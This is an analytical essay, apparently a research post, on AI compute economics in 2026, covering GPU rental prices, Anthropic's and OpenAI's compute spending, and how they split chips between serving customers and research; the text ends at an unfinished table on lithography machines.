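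Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX, disclosed in May 2026, was for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to the investment firm InterCapital, and either side could end it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic has since raised its commitment to as much as $120.5 billion. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that the payments should reach $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything.

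### Anthropic's expensive quarter

Dylan Patel had predicted in March that Anthropic would have to buy compute late and on poor terms. Anthropic had signed fewer long-term contracts than OpenAI because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not want to risk bankruptcy if revenue grew more slowly than planned. Revenue grew faster than planned. Patel expected the company to turn to suppliers it would once have avoided, or to let cloud companies serve its models in return for a share of the revenue.

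In an updated filing for its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed this mainly to $5 billion of compute bought through short-term commitments, which it described as significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year agreements, according to The Tribune (2026). Anthropic normally books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, Hindustan Times (2026) reports, but customers had wanted more than it had available.

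Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure expenses for the quarter were $9.9 billion. If the whole $5 billion fell in that quarter, Anthropic paid short-term prices for about half of that spending, so the marginal price had become a large part of its average price. SpaceX may have been the main seller, since its first contract alone comes to $3.75 billion a quarter.

The loss is weaker evidence than the purchases, because Anthropic also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, which is more than the whole $1.5 billion swing from profit to loss. Adjusted operating income, which excludes such items, rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, but the adjusted margin fell from 19 to 15 percent. The expensive compute therefore probably lowered Anthropic's margin by a few points without causing the loss.

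Anthropic could bear the cost because it was earning more from its compute. Its revenue grew twelvefold in a year while its computing expenses grew nearly fivefold, so spending on compute fell from about $1.50 per dollar of revenue to under 60 cents. Dwarkesh Patel guesses that the company keeps over 80 percent of what customers pay for inference on its best models. At an 80 percent margin, each dollar of inference revenue requires 20 cents of compute. If the price of compute doubled, Anthropic would still keep 60 cents of that dollar, and it would earn nothing if it turned the customer away.

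Anthropic wrote in the filing that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute." It expected to use more short-term compute in the near term. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it had an interest in saying that demand exceeded supply. But it also spent $5 billion at unfavourable prices, which it would be unlikely to have done if it had spare chips.

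### Rationing without a price

When customers want more than a developer can serve, it can raise its prices or limit how much each customer gets. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were cutting prices in 2026 to win market share. They therefore had to use limits for much of the rationing.

A developer can raise the effective price of a subscription by cutting the usage allowance and leaving the monthly fee unchanged. If it cuts the allowance by a third, a subscriber who uses the full allowance pays 50 percent more per token. Anyone who needs more pays the posted price per token, so Ornn treats that price as the marginal price of use.

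Usage limits for peak hours are a more precise tool. A data centre cannot save unused night-time capacity for the next day, so a shortage is worst when the most people are working. Lowering allowances at peak times moves jobs that can wait into quieter hours, so the same chips serve more requests in a day.

Because of this rationing, price indexes understate a shortage, and falling token prices are poor evidence that compute is plentiful. Chip rental indexes have the same problem, since they can record an unchanged on-demand price for chips that are sold out. Phillips argues that falling token prices and rising chip rents leave the AI industry increasingly "underwater", but that conclusion also depends on how many tokens a rented chip produces per hour, which has been rising fast.

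### Has the rise lasted?

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn. Chip rents were still high in late October, two weeks into the sell-off, but weakened in November. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports, citing SemiAnalysis data, that contract prices for B300 and GB300 chips fell by 10 percent that month, the first monthly fall on record for many contracts. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell by 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November.

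Prices in some individual deals fell much further. NOWnews, citing The Information, reports that an executive at a company that sells inference said multi-year rents on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40 percent within weeks. The head of another such company, Featherless AI, had just leased Blackwell chips for three to five years at up to 20 percent below October's average. At a trading event for chip contracts, 59 percent of attendees wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy. SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and it was looking for a new customer to rent about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic reportedly did not want to keep.

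Even so, most of the year's rise remained, since a rent that climbs 120 percent and then falls 10 percent is still almost double its starting level. In the week to 28 November, the B200's rental price rose again, by 4.7 percent to $9.52 an hour, while the B300's fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that Indian startups were paying 20 to 70 percent more for chips than a year earlier and signing three-year contracts to secure them.

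SemiAnalysis attributes the November fall to new supply, according to a report on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most of 2026, nearly all new chips went into five-year contracts, and hardly anyone traded shorter ones. Then several sellers appeared at once:

- Nvidia was helping a group of smaller cloud companies bring over 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
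- SpaceX was building up to 3 gigawatts and planned to offer capacity for short-term rental without having tenants first.
- New American export rules had left about 300 megawatts, previously rented to foreign customers, in need of new tenants.

Much of this capacity won't come online until 2027, but it already affects prices. A buyer who can reserve 20,000 GB300s for February has less reason to accept a high price in December.

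Musk replied to SemiAnalysis that rents were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed mattered little, and were still rising significantly for large, well-connected blocks. This fits the explanation, since the new short-term capacity competes mainly for smaller customers. But Musk gave no figures, and his company rents out large blocks. He also said that SpaceX "desperately" wanted to rent GB300s that were already running, so it could use the unrented part of its own data centre for training.

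Weaker demand may also have played a part. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that businesses' spending on AI was slowing, especially among the heaviest users, who had found that cheap models could do much of their work. Their token use was still growing, so they may not have needed fewer chips. But they had less reason to outbid one another for the best models, which would reduce what developers can afford to pay for chips.

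A few sellers can move the price a lot in a market this thin. SpaceX's planned 3 gigawatts is more than either OpenAI or Anthropic had in total in March 2026. If much of it reaches the short-term market in 2027, rents could fall further even while the large developers remain short of chips.

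## How expensive could compute become?

AI chips cost far more to rent than they had a year earlier, even after prices fell in November. In a summer 2026 essay, Dwarkesh Patel argued that a much larger rise could follow, because a chip that could do a software engineer's job should rent for about 15 times the spot price at the time. He gave himself two hours to write the essay and left several steps of the argument untested.

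### Revenue per chip-hour

His argument starts from two growth rates. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, while the leading developers' compute had grown only threefold. Dwarkesh Patel lists in words what could make up the difference. The same list follows from the definition of gross margin, here the share of revenue that a developer keeps after paying for the compute that serves its customers:

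R = C × s × p / (1 − m)

R is the developer's revenue, C is its compute in chip-hours, s is the share of that compute it uses for serving, p is the price of a chip-hour and m is the gross margin. For example, a developer with a billion chip-hours might use 40 percent of them for serving and pay $2.50 for each. Serving then costs $1 billion, and at a gross margin of 80 percent revenue is $5 billion.

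If revenue grows tenfold and compute threefold, the other terms together have to supply a factor of 3.3. Each could do so alone only by changing this much:

| Term | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share used for serving | 40% | 133% |
| Price of a chip-hour | $2.50 | $8.33 |
| Gross margin | 80% | 94% |

The share of compute used for inference cannot exceed 100 percent, and developers want to keep much of their compute for research. Dwarkesh Patel also doubts that margins will reach about 95 percent, since customers pay a premium only for what a model does better than the next best one. He concludes that most of the adjustment would have to come from the price of compute.

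The identity alone does not support that conclusion. In the example, revenue per chip-hour of serving rises from $12.50 to about $42, and the price and margin only determine how the chip's owner and the developer split it. Compute becomes much more expensive only if customers are willing to pay the $42 and developers compete for chips hard enough that the owners get a good part of it.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

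Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* compares the company's finances in the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Revenue grew 14-fold, while spending on compute, which combines quantity and price, grew 3.8-fold. The share of that spending used to serve paying customers fell from at most 44 percent to at most 27 percent. The margin after serving costs rose from 12 to 85 percent, so each dollar spent on serving brought in about six times as much revenue. Multiplying the three changes, 3.8 × 0.6 × 6, gives roughly the 14-fold growth in revenue.

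So the margin did all the extra work. Dwarkesh Patel believed that the serving share was rising too, but at Anthropic it fell. A margin can't rise like that twice, though. Another sixfold gain would take it from 85 to almost 98 percent, so if revenue keeps outgrowing compute at this rate, more of the adjustment will have to come from the price, as he expects. (Anthropic keeps less than 85 percent in practice. After partner fees and marketing, the figure is 66 percent.)

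Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Growth of 47 percent a quarter would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, while tenfold growth requires 78 percent a quarter. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's annual revenue rate at the end of 2027 would be a little under half the $1 trillion in Dwarkesh Patel's scenario. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* puts total revenue over the next four quarters at about $200 billion if that pace holds, but predicts that growth will slow further.

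More recent figures are hard to interpret because growth has been uneven. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue extrapolated to a year, was $65 billion at the end of July. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that it was $81 billion by November. Run rate therefore rose by a quarter in about three months, which would be roughly 2.4-fold over a year, but Ehsan describes a surge within a single month.

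These differences strongly affect the price of compute. If revenue grows 4.7-fold and compute threefold, the other terms have to account for a factor of only 1.6, which a rise in the margin from 85 to 90 percent would cover. If revenue grows 2.4-fold while compute triples, each chip-hour brings in less than before, so the price or the margin has to fall unless the serving share shrinks.

Anthropic's growth also overstates the industry's, because some of its customers came from OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was growing about 3.4-fold a year before Anthropic overtook it. The two companies' combined run rate was $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion a year later and $105 billion in August 2026, according to You and Bye. They suggest that the acceleration in 2026 may have been temporary, because coding agents became good enough for wide use around the end of 2025 and growth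 could slow again, as it did after the launch of ChatGPT.

Anthropic was short of chips, so its slower growth does not necessarily mean weaker demand. Sacra calculates that its revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72 in the third quarter, partly because of its expensive short-term capacity. But Nolan also reports that price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. A company limited only by its supply of chips would have little reason to cut prices. Anthropic attributes its September price cuts partly to more efficient models and says they preserved its margins, but competition probably played a part.

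### Who gets the extra revenue?

In a second interview in August 2026 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dylan Patel*), Dylan Patel said that a megawatt of compute typically cost $10 to 15 million a year, while Anthropic's revenue had reached $50 million or more per megawatt. Dwarkesh Patel found this gap strange, because if several developers can turn $10 of compute into $50 of revenue, they should outbid one another for chips until most of the difference goes to the chip owners.

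Dylan Patel nevertheless expected most compute to rent for under $20 billion per gigawatt at the end of 2027, even if the leading developers were then earning $70 to 80 billion per gigawatt. He attributed this to how cloud companies raise money. A typical one needs a signed tenant before lenders will pay for the data centre, so it has to agree a price long before it has any chips to withhold. SpaceX and Meta can afford to build first and look for tenants later, which is how SpaceX could charge $25 to 40 billion per gigawatt.

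Ordinary rents already give new suppliers a reason to build. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. With the upfront cost spread over five years, the total is $8.5 billion a year before interest, less than the $10 to 15 billion a tenant pays each year. If factories could supply enough chips, competition would push rents down towards that cost.

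The two Patels' forecasts are further apart than they look, because Dwarkesh Patel's fifteenfold rise is in the rent on an H100, while Dylan Patel's rise from $13 billion to $20 billion is in the rent on a gigawatt. Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt of new chips does three to five times as much computation as a gigawatt of the previous generation. The rent on a gigawatt could therefore rise to $20 billion while the rent on an H100-equivalent fell by about half.

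Dylan Patel described circumstances in which rents would rise much further. For OpenAI and Anthropic to have 100 gigawatts between them by the end of 2028, they would have to take 70 to 80 percent of new compute that year. Anyone can now rent a rack, download an open model such as Kimi and earn more than the rent, so the two companies would have to outbid everyone who does this. He thought they might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, about two to four times the usual rate. He called the 100-gigawatt goal very aggressive, and pointed out that developers can't earn that much per megawatt if regulation or safety concerns keep them from releasing their best models.

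### The wage of a software engineer

Dwarkesh Patel's much higher figure is based on wages. If an H100 could run a human-level software engineer whose work was worth $250,000 a year, and ran all 8,760 hours of the year, it could earn about $28 an hour. He calls this 15 times the spot price, which implies a spot price of $1.90. At the $2.74 buyers were paying in October, the multiple is closer to ten.

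Nobody knows how many chips it would take to fully replace an engineer. In August, the two Patels assumed a round figure of a million workers per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. Dylan Patel's forecasts imply about 130 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide by then, which works out to 250,000 to 1.3 million agents per gigawatt. A gigawatt can run somewhat under a million H100s, so one H100 per worker is a reasonable guess if these agents could do an engineer's whole job.

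As Dwarkesh Patel mentions in the narrated version, StationLM's *Why smarter AI models could drive up compute prices 10x* (2026), the calculation also leaves out nights and weekends. An engineer works about 2,000 hours a year. A chip working at the same speed around the clock would do the work of more than four engineers, and the ceiling would be $125 an hour.

The premise that wages would not fall is more doubtful. If the chips could run 100 million AI engineers, they would add more than three for each of the roughly 30 million people who do the job now. Dwarkesh Patel answers that assuming a fixed amount of work is a mistake, which economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy. Economists generally find that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run, because a larger workforce specialises and innovates more. Patel concedes that a sudden increase of this size may be different.

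A large supply of AI workers would probably make the labor they provide cheaper. Commenters on the essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast's site pointed out that a developer can copy an AI worker immediately, and that the copies buy nothing. Immigrants, by contrast, arrive over many years and spend their wages, which creates work for others. Dylan Patel also expected an extra million engineers to make engineers cheaper.

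How far wages fall depends on how much more software employers would order at lower prices. Suppose 100 million agents joined 30 million engineers, raising the supply of engineering work 4.3-fold. If each 1 percent fall in wages led employers to buy 2 percent more work, wages would roughly halve, and the ceiling on an H100's rent would be $14 an hour. If they bought only 1 percent more, the ceiling would be under $7. These are illustrations rather than forecasts, but both ceilings are well above the October rent. Wages would have to fall by about 90 percent for the ceiling to drop to that level.

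Extending the calculation to every chip raises a larger problem. At a million AI workers per gigawatt, 130 gigawatts would run 130 million workers, and at $250,000 each they would have to earn $32 trillion a year. According to Anthropic's filing, the world's knowledge workers generate more than $40 trillion in value a year, but Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, warns that this is not the same as revenue open to AI companies. Similar chips rent for similar prices, and the price depends on the least valuable job for which someone still rents one, so a few chips could do work worth $28 an hour while the market price stayed far lower. For every chip to rent at $28 an hour by the end of 2027, AI would have to take over most knowledge work at full wages or enlarge the economy enormously.

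Even for a single chip, $28 an hour is the value of the work, and the rent will be lower because an employer who paid an engineer's full wage for an AI would save nothing by switching. Dylan Patel thinks users have so far kept most of the value. His example is the trading firm Jane Street, which he believes earns far more from the tokens it buys than Anthropic makes by selling them. If employers paid half of the $250,000 and the developer paid 30 percent of that to the chip's owner, the high end of Anthropic's split in August, an H100 would rent for about $4.30 an hour.

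Much valuable work also has to wait for events outside the computer. One reader gave the example of drug development, where AI may shorten the design work but the first dose in a human still requires a clinical trial. The reader thought $250,000 might be right for the first engineers replaced, but that the figure could then fall to $50,000. At $50,000, the ceiling would be $5.70 an hour, about twice October's rent.

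### When chips are expensive, which models gain?

Dwarkesh Patel expects expensive compute to strengthen the developers of the best models, and cites the Alchian–Allen effect: adding the same fixed cost to two goods of different quality makes the better one cheaper relative to the other. Suppose a task takes one chip-hour on either of two models, and the developers charge $4 on top of the compute cost for the better model and $1 for the weaker one. If a chip-hour costs $2, the customer pays $6 for the better model and $3 for the weaker one, so the better model costs twice as much. If a chip-hour costs $20, the prices are $24 and $21, so the better model costs only 14 percent more.

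In his own example, by contrast, a weaker model uses more tokens, and therefore more chip time, to get the same result. If it needs two chip-hours and the better model needs one, the better model saves $2 per task when a chip-hour costs $2, and $20 when it costs $20. At the higher price, the better model's developer can charge up to $20 more per task. The saving grows because chip time costs more, but the weaker model uses twice as much compute at either price, so the Alchian–Allen effect is not involved.

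The same arithmetic can favour the weaker model, because the most capable models are often large and use more chip time per token. If the better model needed three chip-hours and the weaker one needed one, the extra cost of using the better model would rise from $4 to $40 when the price of a chip-hour rose from $2 to $20. The comparison depends on chip time per finished task, including failed attempts. The small model is probably cheaper for routine work, but the large model may be the only one that finishes hard problems. Another reader wrote that a thousand copies of the open model GLM-5.5 fail at many tasks that ten copies of Anthropic's Fable 5 can solve.

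The evidence so far is mixed on whether cost deters customers. Willison (2026) cites billing data from 70,000 companies that use Ramp's payment cards. In July 2026, Fable 5 accounted for 8 percent of their spending on Anthropic's models and the older Opus 4.8 for 28 percent, which Willison takes as a sign that Fable's cost had put customers off. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* cites a survey in which 66 percent of companies' AI workloads moved to the newest model within months, while only 11 percent changed supplier to save money. Wing is an investment firm, so it has some stake in this result. Developers are competing on cost per task, and Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5.

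Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what developers can charge. OpenAI cut the prices of two recent models after corporate customers moved tasks to cheaper Chinese ones, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Some readers thought such competition refuted Dwarkesh Patel's argument. Others replied that open models also run on chips and become more expensive when rents rise. The reply is right about rents, because companies running open models also bid for chips, even as the competition reduces developers' margins. Open models lower the demand for chips only where a smaller model does the job with less chip time. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, but their models are so cheap that revenue understates how much people use them.

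### Finding ways around scarcity

Dwarkesh Patel objects to his own argument on the grounds that predictions of scarcity have a poor record. In 1980, the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the following decade. Simon won because their prices fell. High prices encourage producers to dig more mines and manufacturers to use less metal or switch to a different one. Other analysts have found that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades, so the bet is a weak guide to any particular decade.

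He thinks compute is different because its supply responds more slowly and buyers have fewer substitutes. The slow response is well supported for the next few years, because fabs take so long to build. But the incentive to expand is strong. In the August interview, he estimated that $6 billion spent on a fab would add enough capacity to make a gigawatt of chips every year, and that these chips would bring in more than $1 trillion of AI revenue over five years. He assumed $100 billion of revenue per gigawatt, far more than the roughly $50 to 60 billion that Dylan Patel gave for Anthropic, and much of the revenue would have to pay for data centres, power and research. Even a small fraction of it would justify the fab, though. Dylan Patel agreed that production would expand but thought that news of the demand would take years to reach the suppliers at the far end of the chain. Rents could therefore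 rise steeply for some years and still be lower a decade later. Dwarkesh Patel himself expects compute to become cheap again once robots can make chips.

His point about substitutes is weaker, because software is a substitute for chips. The AI Corner, a newsletter that summarised the August interview, reports that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. No metal user in the 1980s could cut consumption nearly that fast. At that rate, the compute needed would fall ninefold in two years, so if the rent on an H100 rose tenfold over the same period, today's chatbot answer would cost about 11 percent more. If rents only doubled, it would cost less than a quarter of what it does now.

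For this reason, several readers rejected his prediction that expensive compute would price out popular uses such as short AI-generated videos. They seem right about videos of today's quality, unless rents rise faster than efficiency improves. Gundlach and colleagues measured a five- to tenfold yearly fall in prices, but that figure would overstate how much efficiency offsets higher rents, because part of such a fall can come from cheaper chips and thinner margins. Customers who always want the newest model benefit less from efficiency gains, since developers tend to spend the savings on making models more capable. Benedict Evans' *Ways to think about token pricing* leaves open whether the best models will keep improving fast enough to outpace the downward pressure on prices.

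Greater efficiency may not lower the rent on a chip either, because cheaper output attracts new uses. If a model needs half the chip time for the same output, rents fall if customers want only a little more output at the lower price, and rise if they want more than twice as much. The history of computing points to strong demand. The economist William Nordhaus found that the real cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, and Epoch AI notes that computers took a growing share of the economy's spending as they became cheaper. But manufacturers could keep increasing the supply of computing power over those six decades, so prices fell despite strong demand.

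## Does serving customers take compute away from research and training?

When customers want more than a developer can serve, the developer can take chips from its own researchers. This is the most direct way demand for inference could slow AI progress. Dario Amodei described it to Dwarkesh Patel with a simplified example. A developer pays $100 billion a year for compute, which it has to order before it knows how much customers will want. It plans to use half for serving, which brings in $150 billion, and half for training. If demand is higher than expected, the developer moves some of the chips meant for research to serving, and its profit goes up. If demand is lower, research gets the spare chips and profit goes down.

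OpenAI's figures moved the way this example predicts. Anthropic's moved the other way.

### OpenAI: from mostly research to an even split

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years. Its data centres had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into computing power by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling at the time. On this basis, computing power grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then to about 1.74 million, faster than electric power because newer chips do more work per watt. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides OpenAI's reported cloud bill by rental prices and gets 1.64 million for the end of 2025.

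According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used more of its compute for research than for serving customers in 2024, and about half for each in 2025. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, roughly three quarters of its $6.8 billion cloud bill. The bill rose to $16.3 billion in 2025, so half would be about $8 billion for research.

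Serving therefore grew more than fourfold, from under $2 billion to about $8 billion, while research grew by about 60 percent. If research had kept its three-quarters share, it would have received $12 billion. Serving took a larger share, but researchers still had far more compute than the year before.

These figures probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks those chips could add as much as 25 percent to OpenAI's fleet, which would raise the share of compute used to serve customers in 2025 to about 60 percent. But Microsoft controls those chips, so OpenAI could not have given them to its researchers.

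### Anthropic: more customers, a smaller share

At Anthropic, the share of compute spending that went on serving fell while revenue grew 14-fold. Tom's Hardware derives the split from the company's filing:

| Compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free use of Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
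| Research, training and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The figure for paying customers is Anthropic's reported cost of revenue. It is an upper limit because cost of revenue usually includes some items besides compute, such as payment processing. Serving paying customers therefore accounts for at most 44 percent of total compute spending for 2025 and 27 percent for 2026. Free use is also serving, although Anthropic does not count it as a cost of revenue. Including it raises these limits to 49 and 34 percent. The rest must be research, training and internal use, so the figure for those is a lower limit.

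Serving customers takes roughly half of OpenAI's compute or more, which people often assume is typical of developers, but it takes less than half of Anthropic's, even with free users included. Using press reports about Anthropic's 2025 finances, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion, or 40 percent of the total, on inference for customers. Those reports fit the filing reasonably well. By the same comparison, the share was about 21 percent for MiniMax and 5 percent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed on the stock market. Their low shares are less surprising because both had little revenue.

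OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares are not quite comparable. Anthropic pays for the chips on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for their own customers, so its accounts include this inference. OpenAI's accounts probably exclude the equivalent inference on its models. Counting both companies the same way would increase the difference between their shares.

Anthropic was short of chips, and it may have spent so little on serving partly because it turned customers away. Its low share for serving therefore does not prove that it had enough compute for everyone. If it turned away as much demand as it served, meeting that demand would have cost up to another $2.4 billion, or 40 percent of what it spent on research, and paying customers would have taken more than half of all its compute. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its chips between customers and research, and nobody outside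 the company knows how much demand it left unmet. The 27 percent share therefore reflects Anthropic's choices as much as its customers' needs.

### Inference that counts as research

Inference could still take most of the compute, because a lot of it doesn't serve customers. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, but the company counts it as research. The same is true of generating artificial training data and testing an experimental model on a set of problems.

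Developers' use of their own models also counts as research. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

Neither company publishes how much of its research compute goes to inference. If half of Anthropic's did, inference of all kinds would have taken about two thirds of the company's compute in early 2026, twice the share used to serve customers. A fall in the share of compute used to serve customers therefore does not mean that a developer needs less of the fast memory that inference requires.

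It also means developers can move chips between customers and research fairly easily. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Willison notes that the company says in a video for investors that it trains and serves Claude on several makers' chips. A rack that generates text for customers during the day could use much the same software at night to generate attempts at reinforcement learning tasks.

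The final training run, which produces the model that a company releases, takes up surprisingly little of the research compute. Denain and Wu estimated how much arithmetic went into each released model, divided it by the speed that chips achieve in practice, and multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3. They compared the result with each company's total spending on research compute:

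| Company | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

These estimates of the share of spending that goes to final training runs are rough. A single video model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's training cost, and that model could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Final runs also keep chips busier than experiments do, so they account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Still, all three central estimates are well under 30 percent. The rest of the money goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that are never released.

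A developer that needs more chips to serve customers could therefore cut its experiments first and leave the next big training run alone. The next model might then arrive on time, and any damage would show up in later models.

### Does serving pay for research compute?

Serving customers also brings in money for more chips. Amodei said no company puts all its compute into training because, without revenue, it could not raise money or sign compute deals for the following year. He also argued that more research compute has diminishing returns. A developer that raises research's share of its compute from 50 to 70 percent has 1.4 times as much for research, which he thinks would make its model only slightly better. Dwarkesh Patel objected that if AI progress is as fast as Amodei expects, a developer should put more than half its compute into research and accept the losses.

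Research compute should stagnate or shrink when demand surges if serving customers mainly competes with research for a fixed number of chips. But if revenue from serving mainly funds more capacity, research compute should grow with that revenue after some delay, even if its share of total compute falls.

So far the figures support the second view. OpenAI's research spending grew by about 60 percent in the year when serving grew fastest, and Anthropic's grew almost fivefold while its revenue grew 14-fold. This doesn't prove that revenue caused the growth, because a better model attracts investors as well as customers. But Anthropic's customers paid for much of it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi quotes the company as having raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still holding $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had used up only about $9.4 billion of investors'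 money, but its compute alone had cost around $19 billion since the start of 2023, so revenue must have covered the rest.

The unspent cash also helps explain why Anthropic kept so much compute for research. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent on serving paying customers left about $4.50 after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. At that return, a company short of money would have moved chips from research to customers and used the proceeds to rent more chips later. Anthropic had plenty of money but too few chips, because it books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. With more revenue, it could have bought little extra research compute that year, apart from the expensive short-term capacity it turned to in the third quarter. Serving and research do compete for compute over a few months, and at Anthropic research seems to have fared well.

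Over several years, revenue matters more. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the middle of 2026, and much of the capacity will arrive from 2027. By November its commitments, including leases, totalled about $895 billion. To recoup this spending, the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that leading developers plan data centres costing far more than their current profits, but that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Serving customers today therefore helps pay for future compute, partly because it persuades investors and suppliers that there will be more customers later.

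If customers stopped coming, Anthropic would for a while have more chips for research than it had planned, since it owes many of the payments whether or not it uses the capacity. But it would struggle to sign the next round of contracts, so less demand for serving could eventually slow research.

### Growth has mattered more than the split

If Anthropic had stopped serving customers in early 2026 and given all its compute to research, its research compute would have risen by about half. According to Epoch AI, the company's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, spending rises by half every three and a half months. OpenAI split its compute evenly between research and serving customers, so it could have doubled its research compute by giving up its customers. Its spending grows threefold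 a year, which means it doubles every seven or eight months anyway.

Spending is an imperfect measure of compute because the price of a given amount of computing usually falls, whereas chip rents rose in 2026. The comparison would still look similar at any growth rate in this range. But if compute grew by only 50 percent a year, OpenAI would need about 20 months of growth to double its research compute, and the number of chips it set aside for customers would matter much more.

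Developers have been able to grow this fast partly because they started with a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
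| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how the two companies divide their chips between their AI labs and other uses, such as choosing which advertisements to show. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. This includes customers' use of Google's Gemini models and chips rented to others, including Anthropic, one of the main rivals of Google DeepMind. DeepMind's researchers compete with these cloud customers for Google's chips.

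The estimate for Anthropic relies on a less neutral source, an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI's figure for a year earlier is 209,000 H100-equivalents, which would mean capacity grew almost sixfold in 2025. But Epoch AI calculated the earlier figure from Anthropic's cloud bill, which grew only 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025. The two growth rates may differ because Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year or because the memo overstated Anthropic's capacity, but the sixfold figure is probably too high.

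OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Forecasts that each would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026 imply another year of roughly fourfold growth in their computing power, while the world's stock was growing about threefold a year. If both rates continued, two companies starting with a 20 percent share would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

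OpenAI and Anthropic can serve more customers and give their researchers more compute as long as they can outbid other users of chips. They would reach that limit sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceX were expanding as quickly.

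## How much AI compute can one lithography machine support?

Once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer outbid other chip buyers, their compute can grow only as fast as factories make new chips. Dylan Patel's claim that EUV machines will limit that growth depends on his calculation in the March 2026 interview that about three and a half machines can produce a gigawatt of AI chips a year. He used Nvidia's Rubin as his example.

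### From wafers to machines

A gigawatt of Rubin equipment requires three kinds of wafers:

| Wafers | Number per gigawatt | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|
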